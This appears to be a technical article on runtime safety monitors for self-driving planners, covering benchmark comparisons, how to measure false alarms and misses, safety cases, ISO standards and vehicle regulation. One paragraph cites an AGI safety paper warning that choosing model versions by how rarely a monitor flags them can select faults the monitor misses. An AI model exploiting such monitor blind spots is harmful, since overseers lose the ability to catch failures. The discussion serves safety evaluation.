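| Addition | Response to danger | Success, familiar routes | Success, unfamiliar routes |
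| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| RSS | Brakes when a distance is too short | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| Speed optimiser | Changes speed along the planned path | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Speed and steering optimiser | Changes speed and path | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| Uncertainty monitor | Slows down when the planner's scores show no clear favourite | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| AESOP, adapted | Continues or goes to a stopping place | 52.5% | 45.0% |
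| AESOP with recovery manoeuvres | Continues or tries a manoeuvre | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| AutoAgent0 | Tries other proposals, then manoeuvres | 82.5% | 85.0% |

RSS reduced the number of successful routes by seven out of 80 on the familiar routes and by six out of 80 on the unfamiliar ones, probably because, as with verification alone, the car could brake but could not continue around a blockage. The driving score, which counts partly completed routes and subtracts penalties, rose slightly, from 70.3 to 73.5 on the familiar routes and from 63.1 to 65.5 on the unfamiliar ones. RSS may therefore have prevented some collisions, but the comparison does not report collisions separately.

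The tested version also differs from RSS as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it, in which the proper response is mandatory. Here, a braking plan replaced the planner's plan only if it passed the verifier and had a higher PDMS-based score, which rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS called for braking, but the car followed the planner's original plan because it had the higher score. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. The result therefore partly reflects the rule for choosing between plans rather than the distances that RSS requires.

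The parameters were also cautious. They match those in the car-following example except for a longer response time of 1 s, and a shorter one might have caused fewer stops. *Fail2Drive* also includes many blocked roads by design and counts stopping there as failure, while RSS is meant to prevent a car from causing collisions in traffic.

The comparison is good evidence that adding a braking rule to this planner in this way makes it complete fewer of these routes. It provides little evidence about RSS in ordinary traffic or in a car with a proper fallback. A fairer test would make the braking mandatory, give the car the same recovery manoeuvres once it has stopped, and count collisions separately from unfinished routes.

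## Measuring whether the monitor is right

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can reject a safe plan, which is a false alarm, or accept an unsafe one, which is a miss. To count either, an evaluator has to know which plans were really unsafe, and the monitor's own verdict cannot settle that. The evaluation therefore has four steps:

1. Define an unsafe plan.
2. Label a set of plans by that definition, using information the monitor does not have.
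3. Compare the labels with the monitor's verdicts and count false alarms and misses.
4. Let the monitor intervene in closed loop and measure whether harm goes down.

### Deciding which plans were unsafe

Defining an unsafe plan is difficult because a car rarely follows a plan to its end. A plan that would steer the car into a lorry after 5 s does no harm if the planner corrects it half a second later. One workable definition is that a plan is unsafe if following it until the next check would leave the car with no way to avoid a collision. Applying this definition requires a simulator that has the true position of every object.

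Researchers often label by outcome instead. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Apollo in CARLA and labelled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within 3 s. They took the labels from the simulator's exact record, which the monitors did not receive as input. The choice of 3 s affects the score. In highway scenes, their learned monitor raised its alarm a median of 4.2 s before the collision, and an alarm that early counts as false because it falls on a frame labelled safe.

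The label also disadvantages monitors that check for something other than imminent crashes. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, RSS flagged none of the unsafe highway frames and only 2 percent of the unsafe junction frames. It predicted crashes poorly in these scenes, but it checks whether a distance is too short, which the labels do not record.

### Labelling a plan the car never drove

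When the monitor rejects a plan, the car does something else, so nobody sees what the plan would have led to. If the car brakes and no crash follows, either the monitor prevented a crash or the plan would not have caused one.

Simulation can supply the missing outcome. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, first let a neural network drive a simulated car without a monitor and recorded the starting conditions and every action. They then replayed each run with a lidar-based monitor, which logged its alarms but could brake only in the last 2 s before a recorded crash. They chose this window to suit the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Any earlier alarm counted as false. Their main measure is

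$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{crashes the monitor prevented}}{\text{crashes without the monitor}}$$

Repeating the run with the monitor switched on would be misleading. A false alarm early in the run might slow the car so that it never meets the vehicle it hit the first time, and the monitor would get credit for a hazard it never detected. However, Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that the replay method leaves out crashes that false alarms cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking.

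The same idea also applies to human interventions. When a safety driver takes over during a road test, *VP-AutoTest* (2025) keeps the driving system running in parallel to test whether it would have handled the situation. The label from any such replay is only as accurate as the simulated behaviour of the other road users.

### Counting by frame and by run

Once the plans have labels, the evaluator can calculate the monitor's precision, its recall (the share of unsafe plans it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe plans it rejects). All three depend on what the evaluator counts as one case.

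In the junction test by Cheng and colleagues, 99 of 132 runs ended in a collision. A monitor based on time to collision flagged all 99, with a precision of 75 percent. Since 99 is also 75 percent of 132, the monitor must have raised an alarm at some point in every run. On the highway, RSS was counted as detecting 3 of 25 crashes, although all its alarms fell on safe frames. In a long run, even a monitor that raises alarms at random has many chances to be credited with a detection.

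### Why almost every alarm can be false

Suppose a planner produces ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the monitor wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of the safe ones. That makes 36 false alarms an hour. If one plan in 100 hours is truly unsafe and the monitor catches 99 percent of those, then 100 hours bring about 3,600 false alarms and one real one. In general, if $p$ is the share of plans that are unsafe, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

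$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Perfect recall would hardly change the result. Only fewer false alarms help:

| False-alarm rate per plan | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 an hour | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 2.8 hours | 1 in 37 |
| 1 in 3.6 million | 1 every 100 hours | 1 in 2 |

For the same reason, precision measured in a test with many crashes does not apply to ordinary driving. At its stricter setting, the learned monitor in *EvoEye* had a frame-level precision of 86 percent at the junction, where 15 percent of the frames were unsafe. If one frame in 3.6 million were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 100,000 would be correct.

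How much this matters depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A car can tolerate 36 alarms an hour if each one only makes it use the planner's second-best proposal, but not if each one makes it brake hard.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

An obvious remedy is to act only after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of $0.001^3$ and would occur about once in 28,000 hours. Waiting for the third alarm would delay the response by 0.2 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

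But consecutive plans come from nearly identical images of the same scene. A shadow that the detector mistakes for an obstacle is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the overall rate stays at 0.1 percent, but each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then form 3.6 episodes, averaging ten plans each. Of these episodes, 81 percent last for at least three plans, so the rule only reduces them from 3.6 to 2.9 an hour. Misses also persist, because a detector that overlooks a car in one frame will probably overlook it in the next.

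The percentages published in *EvoEye* imply the following counts for the learned monitor. At 20 frames a second, waiting for the third alarm adds a delay of 0.1 s.

| Scene and target false-alarm rate | Crash runs flagged: one alarm | Three in a row | Crash-free runs flagged: one alarm | Three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 25 | 42 of 50 | 39 |
| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 16 | 30 of 50 | 19 |
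| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 91 | 26 of 33 | 18 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 55 | 4 of 33 | 2 |

Waiting removed some false alarms in every setting, but far fewer than independence would predict, and it usually lost some real detections.

### Whether interventions reduce harm

Correct verdicts do not guarantee a safer car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the effect on the whole system. If $S$ is a safety score and $M$ a score for progress with the journey,

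$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

One study tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in CARLA, with 53 runs and disturbances such as smoke and sun glare. Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and raised a false alarm in only 6.5 percent of frames. These results did not predict its poor performance in closed loop. The car had accidents in 15 percent of the runs without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of them. It also reduced availability by 80 percent, though that figure is exaggerated because each run ended at the first emergency stop, while a real car could set off again.

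The safety gain can even be negative. In a test with drones, Guerin and colleagues found that rejecting a good landing site sometimes left only worse ones. A driving monitor could likewise reduce safety by rejecting a good plan and switching to a worse fallback.

Adding more monitors tends to catch more errors but also reduce availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three monitors on an aircraft-landing vision system that made errors in about 20 percent of images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of these errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

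When a monitored car still crashes, the evaluator should record whether the monitor failed to raise an alarm or the car overrode it. The first problem requires a better way to detect danger, and the second requires changing the rule for when the car can override the monitor. In the *AutoAgent0* scene with crossing animals, the car overrode RSS, and an uncertainty monitor never raised an alarm.

### Injecting faults

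Good planners fail too rarely to test a monitor thoroughly, so engineers create failures deliberately. They can delete a car from the sensor data, delay a plan or alter the planner's code.

In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues altered Apollo's planner so that it read every speed limit as twice its real value. Their rule monitor recorded 227 violations in 120 s, compared with none in 135 s of normal driving. In other runs, the monitor recorded one collision as many violations because it checked the rule at every simulation step. An evaluator should group such repeated violations into events and count the events.

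Gross faults show that a monitor is connected and running, but they hardly test its precision. The published code for the RSS distance uses the maximum braking of 9.8 m/s² in one place where the formula requires the maximum acceleration of 5.4 m/s². At 20 m/s this adds only 0.3 m to the required distance, because Awaad and colleagues set the response time to 0.01 s. With a response time of 0.5 s, it would add 18 m. Hand-calculated test cases just inside and just outside the limit would expose this kind of mistake.

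*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to generate fault-injection tests and reports that this takes 10 minutes per fault type, compared with an estimated 12 hours by hand. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) randomises the traffic and the moment at which a fault begins, which makes it harder to tune a monitor to a known test. In both cases, the catch rate is measured on injected faults, which may be quite different from a neural planner's own mistakes.

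### Running silently in vehicles

A monitor can also run in real vehicles, logging a verdict on every plan without access to the controls. This is a form of silent testing, which is developed more generally for automated driving in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021) and *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022).

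The main benefit of running a monitor silently, without letting it intervene, is a false-alarm rate measured in ordinary traffic. Silent running also makes labelling easier. If the planner is driving, the car carries out plans that the monitor would have rejected, and the evaluator can see what happens. An uneventful outcome doesn't prove that a plan was safe, though, because another driver may have braked to make room.

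The method is much weaker for measuring misses than false alarms. By the arithmetic used earlier for test mileage, 300 hours without a false alarm show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below one per 100 hours. To show a recall of 99 percent, the monitor has to catch all of about 300 unsafe plans. At one unsafe plan per 100 hours, this takes about 30,000 hours of driving. The log also does not mark misses, so somebody has to find them through crashes, near misses and takeovers.

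### Searching for scenes the monitor misjudges

A search can find misses faster than waiting for them. Many testing tools look for scenes in which the car crashes, but a crash the monitor already detects reveals nothing new about the monitor. Cheng and colleagues search for the monitor's errors instead. For a scene $x$ with $n$ moments, they average the difference between the predicted risk $\hat y_i$ and the true label $y_i$:

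$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

The program changes speeds, positions and timings. It tries more variations of a scene when similar scenes have large or very uneven errors, and otherwise samples the whole range of scenes. It retrains the monitor after every 20 new scenes.

The researchers then tested the monitor on the unsafe frames it had originally missed. After six hours of this search, it caught 31 percent of them on the highway and 48 percent at the junction. It caught 14 and 39 percent after six hours of random scenes, and 13 and 30 percent after six hours of searching for crashes. A symbolic monitor does not learn from examples, but its engineers could use the same search to find rules that need changing, and would then need fresh scenes for the final test. Because the search deliberately collects errors, its results cannot show how often errors occur on the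 road.

### Results that expire with an update

All these figures come from one planner, one monitor and one car. Terrosi and colleagues found that training the neural driver further could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining hazards were of kinds the monitor could not handle.

Suppose a planner causes 100 dangerous situations over some distance and the monitor resolves 95, which leaves 5 crashes. Over the same distance, a retrained planner causes only 20, but they are unusual and the monitor resolves only 8, which leaves 12 crashes. The number of crashes more than doubles even though the new planner causes a fifth as many dangerous situations. A developer therefore cannot estimate the new crash rate by multiplying the new planner's failure rate by the miss rate the monitor had with the old planner.

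Changes to the vehicle can also make a monitor wrong. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a monitor that still used the old vehicle's parameters allowed collisions, mainly when the brakes were weaker or the mass was higher. Updating the parameters eliminated the collisions in the tested range, but the monitor then intervened more often when the brakes were weaker.

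### When one score does every job

Developers can use NAVSIM's driving score, PDMS, to train a planner, decide which plans a monitor accepts and grade the finished system. Each use alone may be reasonable, as in DrivoR's scorer or the PDMS-based verifier in *AutoAgent0*, but a developer who uses one score for all three can no longer detect the failures that score misses.

Suppose 100 of a planner's plans are unsafe. 90 of them get low PDMS scores, but the other 10 score highly, for example because they tailgate a recorded driver who never braked. Training on PDMS removes the 90. The monitor accepts the remaining 10 because their scores are high, and the final grade counts them as good. The published results then show no unsafe plans and no misses by the monitor, even though it missed all 10 unsafe plans it received.

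*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that monitoring should ideally be decorrelated from the training techniques, because its purpose is to catch failures that remain after training. It adds that developers who choose among model versions by how rarely the monitor flags them may accidentally select one whose faults are harder for the monitor to detect, though it expects this effect to be minor. For a driving system, the remedy is to evaluate the result with a measure that was not used to train the planner or set the monitor's threshold, such as collisions in a simulator where other road users react.

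### The direction-conflict monitor

Even an honest comparison with and without a monitor can measure the wrong thing. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses LMDrive, a driving model that takes text as well as images. The paper's main idea, Causal Scene Narration (CSN), is to rewrite the text to link each instruction to the hazards that affect it, as in "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian". The paper also tests a monitor that compares the planned direction with the navigation command.

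The monitor hands control to CARLA's rule-based driver for at least a second in either of two cases:

- The command is to turn left or right, the car has not yet entered the junction, and the last waypoint is less than 20 degrees to the commanded side.
- The car applies the throttle but does not exceed 0.1 m/s within 1.5 s.

For a left turn, a last waypoint 10 m ahead fails if it is 2 m to the left (11 degrees) and passes if it is 4 m to the left (22 degrees). The monitor stops checking direction inside the junction because the car is already turning there, so a correct path looks almost straight ahead.

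The table shows driving scores over 16 routes, each driven five times, with 95 percent confidence intervals. "Tuned" refers to a version with extra training on ranked driving decisions.

| Driving model | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32.5 ± 3.0 | 34.1 ± 2.3 |
| Tuned | 32.5 ± 3.3 | 33.2 ± 1.4 |
| Original with CSN | 42.7 ± 2.7 | Not tested |
| Tuned with CSN | 40.5 ± 3.8 | 35.7 ± 1.4 |

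The two small gains could easily be due to chance. The loss of 4.7 points with CSN is probably real, although the intervals overlap slightly. Yet Li and colleagues logged the monitor's activity in 96 runs of the tuned model, half of them with CSN, and neither rule fired in any of them.

They attribute the loss to another part of the monitor's software, which always limited steering to 0.8 and throttle to 0.9 of full scale. With CSN, the model steered more sharply around hazards, and the limit restricted these manoeuvres. This explanation is plausible, but none of their ten configurations tests the limit without the switching rule. The rule never fired in the test, so the results cannot show whether it would help.

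A second monitor, which braked whenever the time to collision fell below 2 s, did fire, but its false alarms repeatedly stopped the car until it ran out of time. This reduced the tuned model's score from 32.5 to 22.0.

### Figures to ask for

Anyone who claims that a monitor works should be able to supply these figures:

- **The number of unsafe plans in the test, and how many the monitor caught.** The best monitors that Yu and colleagues tested flagged 7 of 9 unsafe trajectories, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 40 to 97 percent. The developer should also state who or what labelled the plans, and by which definition.
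- **False alarms per hour of ordinary driving**, grouped into episodes. A percentage of frames hides how often the car would brake.
- **The share of alarms that would be real on the road**, with the assumed frequency of unsafe plans.
- **The warning time.** In *EvoEye*, the time-to-collision monitor flagged every junction crash, but the median warning was 1.1 s. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long takes only 24 km/h off the car's speed.
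- **Collisions with and without the monitor on the same routes**, including those it caused, with their severity and the number of completed journeys.
- **The number of interventions**, and how many of them the car carried out.
- **The versions of the planner, monitor and vehicle in the test**, and the results of repeating it after the latest update.
- **Every use of the score that grades the result.** If the same score also trained the planner or set the monitor's threshold, the developer should supply a second result from a measure that did neither.

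## Presenting the evidence to an assessor or regulator

To show that the car is safe, a developer has to connect the figures on that list to a claim and state what would make the claim false. Developers usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm summary, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold for every car. Developers can use safety cases to argue for very different designs, but the assessor has to judge the reasoning as well as the test results.

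### A safety case for a monitored planner

The top claim should name the software versions and the conditions of use. For example, it could be "Cars with planner version 12 and monitor version 4, on motorways at up to 25 m/s, pose no unreasonable risk to their occupants or other road users."

"Unreasonable" needs a definition too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) compares the car's overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The new UN rules use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The UN benchmark is probably stricter, because manually driven vehicles include those driven by drunk or tired people.

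The top claim rests on narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions to attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor has the right rules | Proof of the distance rule, legal review of each traffic rule, test sequences with known verdicts | No car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². The rules cover every serious hazard on these roads |
| It has the right facts | Gap errors measured against a reference sensor, the rate at which planner and monitor miss the same object | The test drives included the weather and objects the car will meet |
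| The car responds correctly to a rejection | Track tests of the fallback that start just inside the limit | The brakes achieve 4 m/s² with worn tyres and a full load |
| It responds in time | The longest delay from sensor to brake pressure, measured on a busy computer | The longest measured delay is close to the longest possible one |
| The remaining risk is low enough | Closed-loop tests with and without the monitor, silent running in traffic | The planner's future mistakes will resemble those in the tests |

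An assessor should also check how the claims affect each other. Suppose a developer sets a response time of 0.5 s in the RSS formula and measures the following worst-case delays: 0.12 s for perception, 0.10 s until the next check, 0.03 s for checking and switching, and 0.20 s to build up brake pressure. The total is 0.45 s, so the timing claim holds. To reduce false alarms, the developer then makes the monitor wait for a second alarm before acting, which adds 0.1 s and brings the total to 0.55 s. In the car-following scene, the required distance rises from 40.4 to 42.0 m, but the monitor is still set to 0.5 s and accepts a gap of 41 m. The change improves the false-alarm figures but invalidates the timing claim, and an assessor who read either piece of evidence alone would miss the problem.

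### ISO 26262 and the splitting of requirements

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). A lookup table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. If every rating is at least 1, adding them gives the same result as the table: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Totals below 7 mean QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

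A driverless car travelling at 20 m/s that fails to brake for a stationary lorry could kill people. The situation can arise on most drives, and nobody is ready to intervene. The ISO 26262 ratings for severity (3), exposure (4) and controllability (3) add up to 10, so the requirement to brake gets level D, which demands the most rigorous development and testing.

Few engineers would claim to have developed a large neural planner to level D. The standard lets them instead split a level D requirement between two redundant parts, at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management). The last split is the attractive one for a monitored planner, because the monitor and fallback take on level D and the planner needs only QM.

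This split requires each part to be able to meet the original requirement by itself and the parts to be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for failures that spread from one part to the other and for shared causes of failure, such as a common camera or power supply.

The independence condition is hard to meet because the level D side includes everything the monitor needs. If the monitor relies on a neural network to find the lorry, that network must also meet level D. The standard's software methods suit code that engineers specify and review unit by unit, so they fit learned weights badly. A developer who assigns level D to a distance formula but not to the detector that supplies the distance has not split the requirement correctly. BMW's design, with three separately trained sensor channels and a two-of-three vote, is one attempt to address this problem.

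An integrity level also doesn't specify how often a working network may misjudge a scene. For random hardware faults at level D, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It sets no equivalent target for a detector that runs as built but fails to detect a lorry.

### Hazards without a fault, and standards for AI

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards caused by the limits of a design or by foreseeable misuse rather than by a fault. The European Commission draws the same distinction in its regulation and gives false and missed detections as examples of functional insufficiencies.

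The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, change the design to deal with them, and then test for hazards they haven't thought of. The analysis of a monitor has to cover false alarms as well as misses, since needless braking is itself a hazard. The weak point is that nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the developer has to argue from test mileage or from how rarely new kinds of problem turn up.

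ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the training and test data as part of the safety work, and keep checking the component after release. In the safety case above, it matters most for the claim about facts. An assessor could ask, for example, which requirement led the developer to collect images of overturned lorries, and whether the same images appear in both the training and the test set. The document sets no general acceptable error rate for a neural detector, so the developer still has to justify the chosen rate.

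UL 4600 is about the safety case itself. It lists many topics that the argument must address, including maintenance, remote assistance and the behaviour of other road users, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure during operation whether a claim still holds. For example, if a safety case assumes that no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², the fleet should record every car that does. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a monitor or an acceptable crash rate. A company can therefore follow it and present a complete argument for a risk that a regulator considers too high.

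### Whether a monitor lowers the standard for the planner

The argument for a lower standard of evidence for the planner is that the car never carries out a plan the monitor rejects. If the monitor and fallback can prevent a hazard without help from the planner, extra evidence about the planner adds little for that hazard. Simplex designs and the D and QM split both rest on this reasoning, and so does Pek and Althoff's proof, which holds for any planner. A lower standard also directs effort to the part engineers can inspect.

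The case against is that real monitors check only some hazards, and miss some of the unsafe plans even among those. A simple calculation shows how much a monitor can contribute. Let the planner cause $u$ dangerous situations an hour. The monitor misses a share $m$ of them, and the fallback fails in a share $q$ of the rest. Needless interventions occur $f$ times an hour, and each causes harm with probability $h$. The rate of harm is

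$$H = u\,[\,m + (1-m)\,q\,] + f h$$

Suppose the limit is one harmful event per million hours, the monitor misses 5 percent of dangerous situations, and the fallback fails in 2 percent of the rest. Then 6.9 percent of dangerous situations lead to harm. Without false alarms, the planner is allowed to cause one dangerous situation every 69,000 hours instead of every million, so the monitor relaxes the requirement on the planner by a factor of about 14. A monitor that missed nothing would relax it by a factor of only 50, because the fallback would still fail 2 percent of the time.

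False alarms can use up the whole crash allowance. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of those interventions causes a crash, that adds ten crashes per million hours, which would keep the car over the limit however much the planner improved.

The factor of 14 also depends on which mistakes the planner makes, so the developer has to measure $m$ again after retraining the planner. To show with 95 percent confidence that $m$ is at most 5 percent, the developer has to test the monitor on 59 independent dangerous situations, and the monitor has to catch all of them.

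It is better to decide separately for each hazard how far a monitor reduces the evidence needed about the planner. A monitor with its own distance sensor and a tested fallback can justify accepting weaker evidence that the planner will avoid hitting the car ahead. Most symbolic monitors have neither a rule for interpreting a police officer's hand signals nor the facts needed to apply one, so they should not reduce the evidence required that the planner will read those signals correctly. The standard for the whole car stays the same in both cases.

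### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for two texts that make the safety case central to approving automated cars. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, authorities approve vehicle types and generally recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries such as the United States develop common technical rules and then decide how to put them into national law. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents, lists the texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

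Regulation No. 185 is not in force in 2026. The software vendor Foretellix gives January 2027 as its start date in *NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super Raises the Bar for Autonomous Driving*. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, supports this date, provided that no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. The regulation would then be adopted and take effect on the same day, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. Its number is still in square brackets in the notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

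According to UN News, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks), show that their test methods are credible, store safety-relevant data in the car and monitor the car's performance after sale. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on this system, the safety case and reports on cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

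In these rules, "monitoring" means collecting evidence about cars in service, which a manufacturer can do without checking any plan before the car carries it out. Gardner describes the rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, so a developer may use a runtime monitor as part of the argument but could also argue for a car without one.

Parts of the text that affect neural planners are still unsettled. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the documents. Japan was concerned that investigators may be unable to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of an accident. A monitor's log of facts, plans and verdicts would help with part of this, since it would at least show whether the car had detected the object it hit. The UK pointed out that some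 requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to the working group's mandate in GlobalAutoRegs.

### European, British and American law

The table shows the position in late 2026. In none of these places does the law prescribe a separate monitor that checks each plan.

| Rules | Status | Safety case | Outside assessment |
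| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before late January 2027 | Required | Approval authority, audit of the safety management system |
| GTR No. 26 | Voted through, but needs national action | Required | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for limited uses | Equivalent documentation required | Approval authority or its technical service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, detailed rules unfinished | Expected through the UN rules | Approval and government authorisation |
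| US federal law | No approval before sale | Not required | None before sale |
| California | State permits required | Proposed in 2025 | State agencies review applications |

The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and explain how it operates safely when something fails. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, gives the limit for small series as 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment of March 2026 lifted the limit for automated valet parking. Systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) instead, so a supervised end-to-end car does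 not need approval as a fully automated vehicle.

The UK's Act requires authorised cars to drive safely and legally without human monitoring, and its safety benchmark is careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how the car drives. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval, but the government still has to write secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, operator licences and monitoring in use. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

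US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the draft GTR requires a valid safety case, and countries in the 1998 Agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of it. A country that finds it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing. The US vote for the rules in June did not oblige any American company to write a safety case. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period is scheduled to end in July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The binding federal duty is to report certain crashes that involve automated or Level 2 systems, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew this requirement in a streamlined form.

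California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, while the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Under the DMV's long-standing rules, manufacturers certify that they have tested the vehicle and consider it safe. In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well. The state has been revising these rules, so applicants should check the current text.

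### Who assesses the car and what they can see

In Europe, the assessor is a national approval authority or a technical service, which is a testing organisation that the authority has designated. The manufacturer chooses which country to apply in and pays for the assessment, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be accommodating. Under ISO 26262, the assessor for level D work must be independent of the department responsible for the product but may still work for the same company. What "independently assessed" means therefore depends on who employed the assessor and who could overrule them.

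For an EU application, the manufacturer has to supply a diagram of the software architecture, the main design provisions for safe operation under faults and disturbances, the fallback strategy and the choice of test scenarios. These documents describe the design, but to judge a monitor's error rates, an assessor also needs the logs behind the published figures, the definition of an unsafe plan and the ability to run scenarios that the developer has not seen. A running copy of the planner and monitor in a simulator is more useful than the network's weights, because it would let the assessor search for plans that the monitor wrongly accepts.

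Evidence is harder to access when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised the possibility of approving such a system as a separate technical unit, as regulators already do with tyres and lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid repeated assessments for each vehicle type, but suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. A monitor's supplier, for example, can prove the distance rule once, but the guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² depends on the car. The proposal therefore still requires validation in the vehicle.

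After approval, regulators depend on data from the road. The European Commission has tested whether simple distance measures could serve as safety performance indicators, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. A fleet operator could report RSS margins in the same way. These results support using distance to monitor risk across many drives, but crashes are too rare for it to work as a trigger for braking.

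### How an update affects an approval

The EU regulation requires a software identification number for the approval-relevant software. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to have a process for deciding whether an update affects an approved characteristic. If the update does, the manufacturer must seek an extension or a new approval from the authority.

Retraining a neural planner fits this scheme badly. Under the EU definition, two vehicles belong to the same type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the driving system. A retrained planner can have the same architecture, sensors and description as before, yet drive differently at every junction. The developer and the authority should therefore agree before the first approval which changes count. For a monitored planner, the safety case itself suggests what to test again:

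| Change | Evidence to renew |
| --- | --- |
| Retrained planner | The share of unsafe plans caught, and crashes with and without the monitor |
| Retrained detector in the monitor | Measurement errors, and objects that both systems miss |
| New rule or threshold | Test sequences, proofs and false alarms |
| Different tyres, brakes or vehicle weight | Braking values in the rules, and track tests of the fallback |
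| New computer or operating system | The longest delay from sensor to brakes |

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed a lighter arrangement, an AI management system in which regulators would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes instead of approving each model update again. Companies could then release safety fixes quickly. But a company can follow a good process and still release a planner that makes new mistakes its monitor misses. A reasonable compromise would be to skip the new approval only if the company repeats the tests in the first row of the table and gives the authority the results before release.

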